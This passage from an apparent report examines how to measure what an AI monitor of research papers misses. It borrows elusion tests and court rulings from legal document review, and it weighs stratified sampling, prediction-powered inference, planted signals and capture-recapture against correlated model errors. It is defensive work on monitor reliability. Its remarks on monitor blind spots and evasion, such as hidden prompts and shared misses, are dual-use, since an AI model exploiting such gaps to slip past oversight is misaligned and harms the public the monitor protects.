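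Several of the parties had a commercial interest in the outcome. Relativity makes both of the products that Redgrave compared. On its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, it offers the paper to potential customers, calls the study independent, and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling, a co-author and a managing partner of Redgrave, wrote his summary for Relativity's blog. Cimplifi hosted the documents and supplied the human reviewers. It describes itself as a neutral participant in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) and explains that the reviewers did not know they were in a study. But it is also a Relativity partner that sells work with aiR for Review and promotes that work in *Gold Partner, Gold Standard*.

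These interests are a reason for caution about the AI's lead, since a poor result for the human team helps sell the newer product. They matter less for the gap between 100% and 64%, because that gap reflects badly on a validation method that Relativity's own software offers. The mechanism is also simple enough that readers can see how the gap could arise without trusting the study.

### What the test is good for

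An elusion test measures something narrower than recall, and it can do so accurately. Redgrave's paper defends the 100% figure as accurate for the documents that the software had set aside. Someone who wants to know whether the software is leaving relevant documents unread, rather than how good the readers are, needs a sample of only those documents.

The test can also require less reading than sampling the whole collection. In one example, Bat-Leah calculates that reading 1,078 unreviewed documents and finding three relevant ones would put recall between 83% and 99%. She estimates that sampling the whole collection would mean reading around 5,000 documents, but that sample would give a more precise result, with a margin of five points either way. A range as wide as hers would require reading only about 2,000, so the elusion test saves about half the reading in this example, where roughly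 3% of the documents are relevant.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, an elusion test saves hardly any reading. Showing 80% recall takes about 13,000 clean readings from the unflagged pool, compared with about 14,000 readings from the whole corpus. The two samples are nearly the same size because 98% of the corpus is unflagged.

A small elusion test can show that a monitor is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. If experts read 1,500 unflagged documents and confirm that four are signals, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor missed at least 89 signals and that its recall is below about 47%. Developers can also use the missed documents to learn what kind of hazard the monitor fails to detect, but if they use those documents to repair it, they need a fresh sample for the next test.

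Signals that experts dismissed are far easier to find when validating a monitor than in a large legal review, because there are far fewer dismissed documents to reread. Reviewers in Forrest's example had rejected 750,000 documents. In the 100,000-document corpus, experts would have dismissed only 1,920 of the documents that the monitor flagged, and a second expert could reread them all in about 100 hours at the lawyers' speed. That is less than a sixth of the reading needed to show 80% recall, and the dismissed documents probably contain a higher proportion of signals than the unflagged ones.

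## What proof of a good search have courts required?

American courts have required parties to prove that a search was reasonable, but not that it found everything. Judges have generally not accepted a recall figure as sufficient on its own, and have also considered how a party tested its search, what the missed documents contained and how much work a better search would take. Some have ordered that people review random samples from every pool of documents without seeing how the documents had been classified. Others have refused to order any proof because the opposing party could not point to a specific failure.

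### Reasonable, not perfect

*Report and Recommendation* (Francis, 2021) explains that federal rules require a party to make "a reasonable inquiry" when its opponent requests documents. The rules also limit requests to what is proportional. A court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the benefit of more searching justifies the burden. The searching party may choose any reasonable method. For a software-assisted search of hundreds of thousands of documents, a reasonable method includes checking the results.

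Lawyers were at first unsure whether judges would accept such software. In *Da Silva Moore*, a 2012 case, Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his assurance that lawyers no longer need to worry about being the "guinea pig". His approval did not settle how to check the results. A year later, Douglas Forrest, the consultant who went on to write for ACEDS about the flaws of elusion tests, submitted a declaration on the subject in the same case.

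### Blind readers for every pile

The test that later courts have most often copied comes from Gilbert (2018), *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, issued in a lawsuit over the price of chicken. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the case involved nearly 30 defendants and almost a decade of conduct in an industry worth $20 billion to $30 billion. The judge appointed Maura Grossman as special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case for the court, and the order was the result.

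Under this order, a party that had used TAR had to randomly draw 500 documents that its reviewers had accepted, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. It then mixed them together and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case but wasn't told which group a document came from or how it had been classified. At 20 documents an hour, the reading would take 150 hours. A party whose reviewers had read everything had to do a similar test, with 2,500 of the documents they had rejected.

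The party then gave its opponent the decision on each document, the recall estimate and copies of any relevant documents its review had missed, except those protected by legal privilege. Gilbert said an estimate of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but a review could be adequate with a lower estimate or inadequate with a higher one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or merely repeated what others contained. If a substantial number of new and important documents remained, the review had to continue. Grossman would settle disagreements, subject to appeal to the court.

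The test had two gaps. The lawyer reading the sample could have taken part in the original review, and might repeat a mistake even without seeing the earlier verdicts. More seriously, the test covered only documents that had survived keyword searches and other filters, on the assumption that these had worked. It could not have detected the loss in the Biomet case, where keyword searches discarded most of the collection. The plaintiffs could, however, ask for a few employees' email to skip the keyword searches.

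### Two proposals that failed

In 2021 Francis had to resolve a dispute about that keyword stage. Buyers accused BASF, Dow and other makers of diisocyanates, chemicals used in polyurethane foam, of conspiring to raise prices. The companies had collected more than ten million documents. Both sides accepted that keywords would narrow the collection before TAR software ranked what remained, but they disagreed about which keywords to use and how to test the result.

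The companies proposed to estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample, stop reading when they had found 70% of that number, and then check with an elusion test. In Francis's example, 72 of 2,400 documents sampled from a collection of 100,000 are relevant. That is 3%, which implies about 3,000 relevant documents in total, so reviewers would pause after finding 2,100. But the sample is consistent with a total from about 2,350 to 3,770, so recall at that point could be anywhere from 56% to 89%. The elusion test then shows that 5% of the 30,000 unread documents are relevant, so recall is only 58% and the reviewers have to resume reading.

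The plaintiffs wanted experts to read 5,000 documents blind: 500 that reviewers had accepted, 1,500 they had rejected, 1,500 the software had ranked too low to read, and 1,500 the keyword search had excluded. They also wanted the review to continue until the last two batches contained few relevant documents and none that was new or more than marginally relevant.

Francis recommended denying both sides' motions. He objected to the companies' plan mainly because it tested only the TAR stage. Grossman, now the plaintiffs' expert, pointed out that if the keywords and TAR each kept 70% of the relevant documents, a company could report 70% recall after handing over fewer than half of them. At the hearing, the companies said they had always meant to count the relevant documents that the keywords missed. Francis called this a marked change, because they had criticised the plaintiffs' test for counting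 those documents.

His second objection was that the companies would ignore the contents of the last documents reviewed. Their software constantly reranked the unread documents, so the final batches should show what kind of material came next. The reviewers could stop if those batches held only routine invoices, but should continue if they held important evidence. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop reading, but it is weak proof that nothing important remains, because the software will give a low rank to any important evidence it fails to detect.

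The companies had not properly tested their keywords either. Their terms kept 29% to 55% of each company's documents, compared with 67% to 87% for the plaintiffs' terms, but the companies had not systematically checked what relevant documents the narrower terms would miss. They had tried the terms on documents previously given to the Justice Department, which proved little because someone had already selected those as relevant. They also wanted the phrase "in person" to count only when a competitor's name appeared in the same document. Francis pointed out that an employee might just as well write about an in-person meeting "with Joe". He thought it mattered less if the keywords let through irrelevant documents, because the software would rank the documents afterwards.

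The plaintiffs failed because a court should not impose one side's method while the other side can still devise a reasonable one. Their stopping rule could also force reviewers to keep reading invoices that were technically relevant but useless. Francis thought they also overreached by counting reviewers' mistakes in the recall estimate. Courts had generally not required this, and by the time recall is calculated, it is too late to retrain a careless reviewer. He suggested that a court could instead raise the target slightly, for example from 70% to 72% or 75%.

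That last argument now looks weak. In Redgrave's study, counting reviewers' mistakes lowered recall from 100% to 64%, more than an allowance of two to five points would cover. Choosing the right allowance would also require knowing how many mistakes the reviewers had made, which the plaintiffs' sample would have measured.

The court adopted the whole report a month later, according to the commentary in The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023). It had rejected a recall figure that covered only one stage, but it did not order the companies to read the plaintiffs' 5,000 documents.

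### Later courts ask for more

The Northern District of California went further in litigation by passengers who said that Uber drivers had sexually assaulted them. Its *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) resolved many disputes about Uber's search for documents. Uber wanted to run its own test and then decide whether to keep looking. The plaintiffs wanted their own reviewers to reread the test sample without seeing Uber's decisions, record every disagreement and take unresolved ones to the court. The two sides would discuss a remedy if recall fell below 80% or if the missed documents included new or significant ones. Uber objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much say and that no conceivable TAR method was likely to reach 80% recall.

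The court adopted the plaintiffs' procedure but added that recall below 80%, "or even lower than 70%", would not necessarily make the review inadequate, depending on how many documents Uber had missed and what they contained. The court let Uber apply keywords before TAR, but over Uber's objection it told the parties to work out how to establish *end-to-end recall*, which is measured against all the relevant documents in the initial collection, before any keywords, software or human review. It also barred Uber from using text-based filters to discard documents they cannot read, such as images and some spreadsheets.

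The court cited Forrest's testimony for the plaintiffs. He later wrote for ACEDS that the court had rejected a proposal by Uber to use only an elusion sample. The March 2024 order does not support this account, and his footnote gives the case number of a different lawsuit. Uber had offered to report how many relevant documents its test found among those reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those nobody had read. The dispute was largely over who could check these judgments of relevance and what would happen if the results were poor.

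A court rejected an elusion-based plan in April 2025, in litigation over insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted its test to exclude documents that had gone through quality-control review. The plaintiffs wanted samples from everything the TAR process covered. Judge Singh was reluctant to impose one side's test on the other, but found that the authorities "appear to recommend, if not require, a statistically sound methodology". Express Scripts had not shown that its plan was reasonable, so the judge ordered the method from the chicken case. The judge sided with Express Scripts on when to stop reading, and declined to set a stopping point in advance.

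### Who gets to check

An opponent who knows the case can find relevant documents that the search missed and that a random sample is unlikely to contain. In a 2023 patent dispute summarised by the law firm Sidley, Deal Genius read a random sample of 2,397 documents from the roughly 660,000 it had not handed over. It found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Its opponent, O2COOL, then asked it to run another search on the same 660,000. That search returned 28 documents, all relevant, and a further search returned another 18. The special master ordered Deal Genius to hand over the 18 as well and said that the 0.08% might be "misleading", partly because the sample had contained none of the 28.

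The sample had not gone wrong. It covered less than 0.4% of the pile, so it had about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 28. The special master calculated that a rate of 0.08% implied about 530 missed documents, and an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 70 to 2,000, so another 46 should not have been surprising. But the sample could not show where the missed documents were, and O2COOL had a good idea of where to look.

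Courts have not settled how much of a search an opponent may see, as three orders by magistrate judges in northern California showed within a week in July 2026. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accused LinkedIn of running a monopoly. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 keyword searches, then have Relativity's generative AI product decide which documents were relevant, with people checking samples. The subscribers wanted LinkedIn to skip the keywords and disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI.

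According to Toal and colleagues, the judge treated the AI as another form of TAR and refused both requests. Running it on every file would have been expensive, and the subscribers had never argued that the searches were too narrow. The judge told the parties to discuss the searches and let them return if they could not agree. The request for error figures failed because courts dislike inquiries into how a party searched and expect whoever is asking to identify a "specific deficiency". The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents. This rule protects companies from endless demands, but the other side often needs the error figures to find a deficiency.

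The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had better grounds the next day in a separate case against Uber. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents, which it described as a quarter of the total. The FTC called the implied total of 72,000 "shockingly low". Uber replied that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total was probably nearer 156,000. Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents as relevant, and the two sides disagreed about whether this was because the keywords were broad or because the reviewers were too strict.

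Judge Hixson saw no way to answer that without data, so he ordered Uber to show the FTC 300 documents chosen at random from those its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first training set. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away.

A sample of 300 rejected documents can be enough to show that reviewers are too strict. Suppose they accept 100 of every 1,000 documents, and 30 of the 300 sampled are relevant. Then about 90 of the 900 they reject are relevant. Even if all 100 accepted documents are relevant, the reviewers recognise only about 100 of 190, or 53%.

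The third order, in *James v. Cerebras*, approved terms the parties had negotiated. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* lists what a party using AI must disclose, including the model and its version, any filtering beforehand, the types of document the AI will not read and every prompt. If the party changes a prompt, it must send its opponent a marked-up copy within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejected, and both sides expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. The disclosure terms are strict, but a 3% ceiling is too loose to show good recall when relevant documents are rare.

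### A model protocol

Parties could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on a test in advance. Bruce Hedin drafted a protocol for this, which The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, and IEEE, an engineering association, published in 2023. Under the protocol, the searching party keeps control of its method and doesn't have to reveal its training documents, but it must name the software and the people accountable for the results, cite evidence that the method has worked elsewhere, and test each stage on blind samples.

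The table compares its samples with those in the two antitrust cases.

| | Accepted | Read and rejected | Never read | Dropped by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken case, ordered | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | none |
| Diisocyanates plaintiffs, not ordered | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Model protocol | 400 | 3,400 from both piles together | (included at left) | 6,000, plus 400 that the keywords kept |

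The keyword stage passes if it drops no more than one relevant document for every ten it keeps, which means a recall of at least 91%. The review that follows passes at 75% recall. A search that barely met both standards would find about 68% of the relevant documents. Both thresholds apply to the estimate rather than its lower confidence bound, so a search that falls short can pass because of a lucky sample.

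Each stage must also pass a second test, which even a search with 95% recall can fail. Reviewers examine every relevant document in the sample that the search missed, and ask whether it might help decide the case and whether it contains anything that the retained documents do not. If any document meets both conditions, the keywords need changing or the review may need supplementing.

The Future Society and IEEE also let the opponent supply up to 500 documents as examples of what to look for. The opponent can invent these, which helps if it is worried about something rare and has no real example. The searching party may ignore the examples, but it must disclose whether it used them in training, and ignoring them leaves it open to challenge if the results have an obvious gap.

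### What a monitor can borrow

Research monitoring can use blind reading and end-to-end recall with almost no changes. The experts who read the sample should have had no part in the original review, and the recall figure should account for files whose text the software could not extract. A new model or prompt can change what a monitor misses, so an operator could follow the Cerebras terms and record the model version and prompts used for each recall figure. If publishing the prompts would help people evade the monitor, the operator could show them to an auditor instead.

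Judging misses by their importance and novelty suits research monitoring even better than lawsuits. If a flagged paper reports the same capability as a missed one, the miss does little harm. But if the missed paper is the only evidence of a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous, finding 95% of the other signals does little to make up for it. Experts who confirm a miss should record how serious it is and whether any flagged document contains the same result. Someone other than the operator should make that judgement, because the operator has an incentive to call its own misses marginal.

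This cannot replace a count, though. Suppose three of the 20 signals missed in the 100,000-document corpus are serious. A sample of 3,400 unflagged documents, the size used in the model protocol, would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of them. The guidelines published with the *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* say that when relevant documents are extremely rare, there may be no sample that is both affordable and informative, and that parties then need other kinds of evidence.

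Monitoring of AI research should not adopt the customary 70% to 80% recall as its target. That range reflects what courts have considered proportionate in disputes that are mostly about money, where several emails often prove the same point. The proportionality test is more useful because it allows more checking when the stakes are higher. An operator looking for evidence that could help someone start a pandemic could justify far more expert reading than a company looking for emails about a fan.

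A lawsuit also involves a fixed collection of documents. The parties can negotiate whose files to search and for which dates, then run the search and test it once. The AI research literature keeps growing, and a monitor's operator usually decides alone which sources to include.

A monitor also has no opponent to demand checks. O2COOL, the FTC and Uber's passengers all pressed for checks because they stood to gain from finding more documents. The people put at risk by a missed signal will probably never hear of it, and the researchers whose paper contained the signal have no reason to report that the monitor missed it. The operator's incentives are better than a company's in one respect, because the operator wants to find signals while a company may be relieved to miss an incriminating email, but the operator also wants its monitor to look good.

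Outsiders have an advantage over litigants because most of the documents are public. Anyone can search arXiv, whereas O2COOL had to ask Deal Genius to run its searches. An operator could publish a list of everything it collected and let vetted researchers ask whether the monitor had flagged a particular paper. The researchers could then look for misses where they expected them, and the operator wouldn't have to publish a list of the most dangerous papers.

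Judge Hixson could order Uber to show its rejected documents and, if they revealed a problem, to retrain its software. These researchers would still have no one who could order a monitor's operator to do the same, unless a funder or government had made independent checks a condition of its support.

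## Can the misses be measured with fewer expert readings?

The number of expert readings cannot be cut by much if the result has to be a guarantee. In the 100,000-document corpus, a plain elusion test needs about 13,000 readings that find no misses to show 80% recall, and a monitor with exactly 80% recall passes only 6% of the time. Reading more where misses seem likely hardly reduces the total, but it can give the operator a much better chance of passing. Other methods need far fewer readings, but their results depend on assumptions about the missed signals that the operator usually cannot check.

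### Reading more where the monitor was unsure

Most monitors give each document a score and flag those above a threshold. An operator can divide the unflagged documents into groups by score and have experts read more from the groups where misses seem likely. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged documents scored just below the threshold, and 15 of the 20 missed signals are among them. If experts read all 8,000 and find the 15, they only have to estimate the misses among the other 90,000, which they do by reading a random sample.

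The monitor and the extra reading have now found 95 signals. Their combined recall is at least 80% as long as no more than 23 signals remain, so the sample has to rule out 24. This takes

$$90{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/24}\right) \approx 10{,}600$$

clean readings. Only five signals actually remain, so the chance of a clean sample is about 54%. The whole procedure takes 18,600 readings, more than the plain test's 13,000, but it is nine times as likely to succeed.

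This result applies to the monitor and the extra reading combined, which together found 95% of the signals. For the monitor alone, the 15 extra finds count as misses, and the sample must show that no more than five others exist. That takes about 35,400 clean readings and succeeds only 8% of the time. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more signals, not from measuring the misses better. An operator who advertises the higher recall has to keep reading the near-threshold documents.

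Experts can also read a sample from each group instead of all of one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to combine the results. The operator calculates an upper limit $U_i$ on the misses in each group and adds them up:

$$\text{missed signals} \le U_1 + U_2 + \cdots + U_k.$$

The operator has to split the 5% chance of error among the limits, so each limit is somewhat higher than it would be alone. The operator also has to finalize the groups before seeing any audit labels.

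The guarantee holds wherever the misses are, but if the operator guesses wrong about where to look, the test needs more expert readings and fails more often. Suppose only five of the 20 misses were near the threshold. Experts would then need about 11,500 clean readings from the other 90,000 documents, and would get them only 13% of the time.

Such wrong guesses are likely, because a model can be confident about its mistakes. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 a probability of fraud below 1%. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested language models on 7,741 abstracts, 71 of which belonged in a literature review. Most of the models struggled to find the 71, and their confidence scores were not very reliable. Documents that a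 keyword filter rejects have no score, so any signals among them would be in the group that experts read least.

The method of calculating the limit matters too. Wu and colleagues tested three methods that choose which items to label partly by how uncertain the model is, then calculate a range with a standard approximation. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, ranges that should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time did so only 63% to 82% of the time. When transactions were chosen uniformly at random, the ranges contained it 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes cause this problem. If a sample contains none of them, the estimated fraud rate is too low and looks more precise than it is. Exact limits for each group avoid this problem because they don't rely on the approximation.

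### Letting a second model label everything

If a monitor's scores were accurate probabilities, they could replace expert reading altogether, because the sum of the unflagged documents' scores would be the expected number of missed signals. Yang and colleagues use a version of this method to decide when to stop a legal review, but caution that its assumption rarely holds exactly. Small errors in the scores matter when signals are rare. If the average score of the 98,000 unflagged documents is 0.02%, they should contain about 20 signals, and recall is 80%. If the correct average is 0.1%, they should contain about 98, and recall is 45%.

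*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses expert labels to correct such errors. A model labels every document in the pool, and experts label a random subsample. The model's average error in the subsample is then subtracted from its result for the whole pool. For yes-or-no labels, the estimated share of signals is

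$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool, $m$ the size of the subsample, $\hat{Y}$ the model's label (1 for a signal, 0 otherwise) and $Y$ the expert's. The model can be bad without biasing the estimate, because the subsample reveals how bad it is.

Suppose the operator brings in a second language model that recognises 60% of signals and wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless documents as signals. In the unflagged pool, it would pick out 12 of the 20 missed signals and 490 harmless documents, or 502 in total. Experts then read 1,500 random documents from the pool, each representing about 65. If they find seven of the model's false alarms and none of the signals it overlooked, the estimate is

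$$502 - 7 \times 65.3 \approx 45$$

missed signals. With six false alarms the estimate is 110, and with eight it is minus 21.

The estimate is this unstable because false alarms far outnumber signals. With a plain random sample, the variance depends on the number of signals in the pool, here 20. With prediction-powered inference, it depends on the number of documents that the model and the experts would label differently, here 498 (490 false alarms and eight signals the model overlooked). This follows from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) when the model has labelled the whole pool. Using the second model therefore makes the variance about 25 times larger than with a plain random sample. The model would reduce the variance only if it raised fewer than 12 false alarms among almost 98,000 harmless documents.

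A refined version gives the model's labels a weight between zero and one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as expert labels alone. For rare signals, the share of expert readings that the best weight saves is roughly

$$\text{recall of the second model} \times \text{precision of the second model},$$

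both measured on the unflagged pool. In the example this is 60% times 2.4%, or about 1.4%, which saves 21 readings out of 1,500. A model with 90% recall and 90% precision would save about four-fifths of the readings, but a model that good should be doing the monitoring.

In practice the operator doesn't know the best weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that estimating it from the expert labels can give a worse result than ignoring the model, unless the model's labels correlate strongly enough with the experts' labels, given how many documents the experts read. A subsample of 1,500 documents will usually contain no missed signals, so it gives the operator almost no basis for choosing a weight.

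The method also requires that the audit labels not be used to build the second model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train and correct the model makes the errors look too small and the ranges too narrow. An operator who adjusts the second model's prompt after reading the experts' verdicts would make this mistake.

Even when the operator follows these rules, the usual ranges are approximate. In Wu and colleagues' fraud data, prediction-powered ranges contained the true rate 92% of the time, as did ranges from plain random sampling. The subsamples contained about 5.6 frauds on average. A sample of 1,500 from the unflagged pool would contain 0.3 missed signals on average, so its range would be even less reliable.

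### Testing on known or planted signals

Another approach is to run the monitor on documents that experts have already identified as signals and count how many it flags. This requires almost no new expert reading, but it measures recall only for signals like those in the test.

Suppose 60 of the 100 signals in the corpus name a well-known pathogen or weapon, and the monitor finds 57 of them. It finds 23 of the other 40, which describe their hazards less directly, so its overall recall is 80%. The operator then tests it on 100 older papers that all name a well-known pathogen, and it finds 95. If the operator treated these papers as a random sample of the signals in the corpus, they could claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 90%. That is true for papers that name a pathogen, but it overstates recall for the whole corpus. Testing on 1,000 such papers would narrow the confidence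 interval without correcting this error.

The worst source of test documents is the pool that the monitor itself flagged, because it can already find those documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that relevant documents found this way are not a fair sample of all relevant documents. Signals that people found without the monitor's help are much better, such as the tools that experts added to RAND's list from their own knowledge.

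A random sample of signals would remove the bias, but collecting that sample would again require many expert readings. Under Grossman and Cormack's rule, for example, a legal review continues until it has found a set of ten relevant documents drawn at random. At a prevalence of 0.1%, drawing those ten would take about 10,000 readings.

Planted signals can cover hazards the operator has no real examples of. The operator might take a known signal and remove the pathogen's name, or move the hazardous result from the abstract to a table. The altered papers should go into the collected corpus, not straight to the language model, so that the test includes the keyword filter. If they reach the expert reviewers unannounced, they also test whether the reviewers dismiss real hazards.

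Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a guarantee for a limited version of this test. The operator fixes a procedure for altering documents, applies it to a random sample of signals, and counts the signals with at least one altered version that the monitor misses. If none of 14 signals has such a version, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 19% of all signals do. The guarantee covers only the alterations that procedure makes. A monitor that detects paraphrased hazards could still miss one described in Chinese or shown only in a diagram. The test also needs a random sample of signals, so it doesn't reduce the number of expert readings.

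Even a small collection of known signals helps find faults. If the monitor misses one, the operator can trace the document containing it through each stage, see where it was lost and look for others lost the same way.

### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same *capture-recapture* method can estimate the number of signals from two monitors that search the same corpus separately. Experts read what each one flags. If the monitors find $n_A$ and $n_B$ signals and have $n_{AB}$ in common, the estimated total is

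$$\hat{S} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}}.$$

Suppose there are 100 signals. Monitor A finds 80 and monitor B finds 60, with 48 in common. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, which is correct. A found 48 of B's 60 signals, or 80%, so it probably found about 80% of all signals. Experts don't need to read anything that neither monitor flagged.

The reasoning works only if A is no more likely to find the signals B found than the ones B missed. If the two monitors share blind spots, they will have more signals in common. With 57 in common, the estimated total falls to 84 and A's recall appears to be 95%, although it is still 80%. The monitors have found 83 different signals between them, so the operator would conclude that about one remains, when there are actually 17.

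This can happen even with dissimilar monitors, because some signals are harder to find than others. In the corpus where 60 signals name a well-known hazard and 40 don't, A finds 57 of the 60 and 23 of the 40, while B finds 50 and 10. Even if the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated within each group, both will find about 53 of the same signals. The estimated total is then about 90, and A's recall appears to be 89%.

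A shared keyword filter is worse, because both monitors miss everything it removes. If the filter drops half the signals, capture-recapture can at best estimate the number that remain.

No statistical refinement can turn this estimate into a guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from a flagged pool cannot put an upper limit on the number of misses outside it. Their proof applies here too, because the documents that either monitor flagged form one larger flagged pool. The estimate of the remaining misses depends entirely on the assumption that the monitors fail independently.

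### How often models make the same mistakes

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that language models' mistakes overlap considerably, even when different companies built the models. None of the studies below measured missed hazards in research papers, so they can show that independence is a poor assumption but not how much the misses would overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions (13% expected by chance) and 60% on another (33% by chance). More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and designs. This makes it less likely that better models will improve the reliability of capture-recapture.

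*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme figure of 87% for legal questions. But these percentages are of little direct use for judging monitors, because a monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict, so two monitors that are wrong about the same document always give the same wrong answer. Capture-recapture depends instead on how often they are wrong about the same documents.

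Correlation between errors measures that more directly. It is zero if two models' mistakes are unrelated and one if the models always make mistakes on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli calculated that the nine verdicts together carried about as much information as two independent ones.

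*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.25 when 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. In a related test using the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

In their other experiment, which was closer to screening papers, Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared these ratings with human ones. Their regression implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes both models appear to err in the same direction.

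Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula that converts a correlation into an overlap. If two monitors miss shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the signals and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

The table applies this to two monitors that find 80 and 60 of the 100 signals. The correlation of 0.46 is from the example in which both monitors find the same 57 signals, and 0.61 is the highest correlation possible for these two monitors.

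| Correlation | Missed by both | Found by both | Estimated total | Apparent recall of monitor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 48 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 13 | 53 | 91 | 88% |
| 0.39 | 16 | 56 | 86 | 93% |
| 0.46 | 17 | 57 | 84 | 95% |
| 0.61 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 100% |

At the averages Gorbett and Kohli report, a monitor with 80% recall would appear to have 88% or 93%. In the last row, B finds nothing that A missed, so A appears to have 100% recall.

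Operators cannot find these shared misses by reading only the documents on which the monitors disagree. In the literature review *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), people resolved disagreements between models from DeepSeek and Mistral. The review acknowledges that the two models may fail in the same way.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no experts. They give each model both a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. A monitor could similarly be asked whether a paper contains evidence of a hazard and, separately, whether it contains none. Contradictory answers would reveal an error. But a model that has overlooked the hazard will probably answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and the check would miss this error because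 the answers are consistent.

### From counting misses to finding them

Of the four methods, only stratified sampling gives a guarantee when signals are this rare, because experts still read a random sample of everything they have not read in full. Prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate, but its range is trustworthy only if the subsample contains enough signals. Capture-recapture usually overestimates recall, but a low estimate can still expose a bad monitor because the true recall is probably even lower. Known and planted signals expose particular faults, but they can show how common those faults are only if they are a random sample of all signals.

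A second model is more useful for finding missed signals than for counting them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A monitor can therefore flag a document when any of its models does, leaving experts to remove the false alarms. *SciLitBench* (2026) used a similar rule to screen papers for a literature review, including a paper if either of two groups of models gave it enough votes. This found every relevant paper in a labelled set, with a precision of 27.5%, and cut human reading by about 90%. Precision would be much lower if only one document in 1,000 were relevant.

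The second model in the earlier example flagged 502 documents that the first had not. If experts read all 502, they will find 12 of the 20 missed signals, which brings the total found to 92. They then need about 11,400 clean readings from the rest of the pool to show that the two models together have at least 80% recall, and they have a 37% chance of getting them. The total is about 11,900 readings, which is 1,100 fewer than the plain test needs, and the chance of success is six times as high.

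If the two models share blind spots and the second finds only three of the 20, the total rises to about 13,500 readings and the chance of success falls to 9%. The operator has then wasted about 500 readings, but the guarantee still holds if the experts get a clean sample. With capture-recapture, the same shared blind spots would have produced a recall estimate of 95% when the true recall was 80%.

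## Why might a validated monitor fail later?

A validated monitor can fail later because validation tests one version of the monitor on one corpus, and both change. Operators rewrite prompts, suppliers replace models, researchers turn to new kinds of hazard, and some authors already write with AI readers in mind. The validation results may still hold for the documents tested, but after such changes they are a poor guide to how the monitor will perform on new ones. The monitor also misses evidence that never reaches the corpus.

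### When the monitor changes

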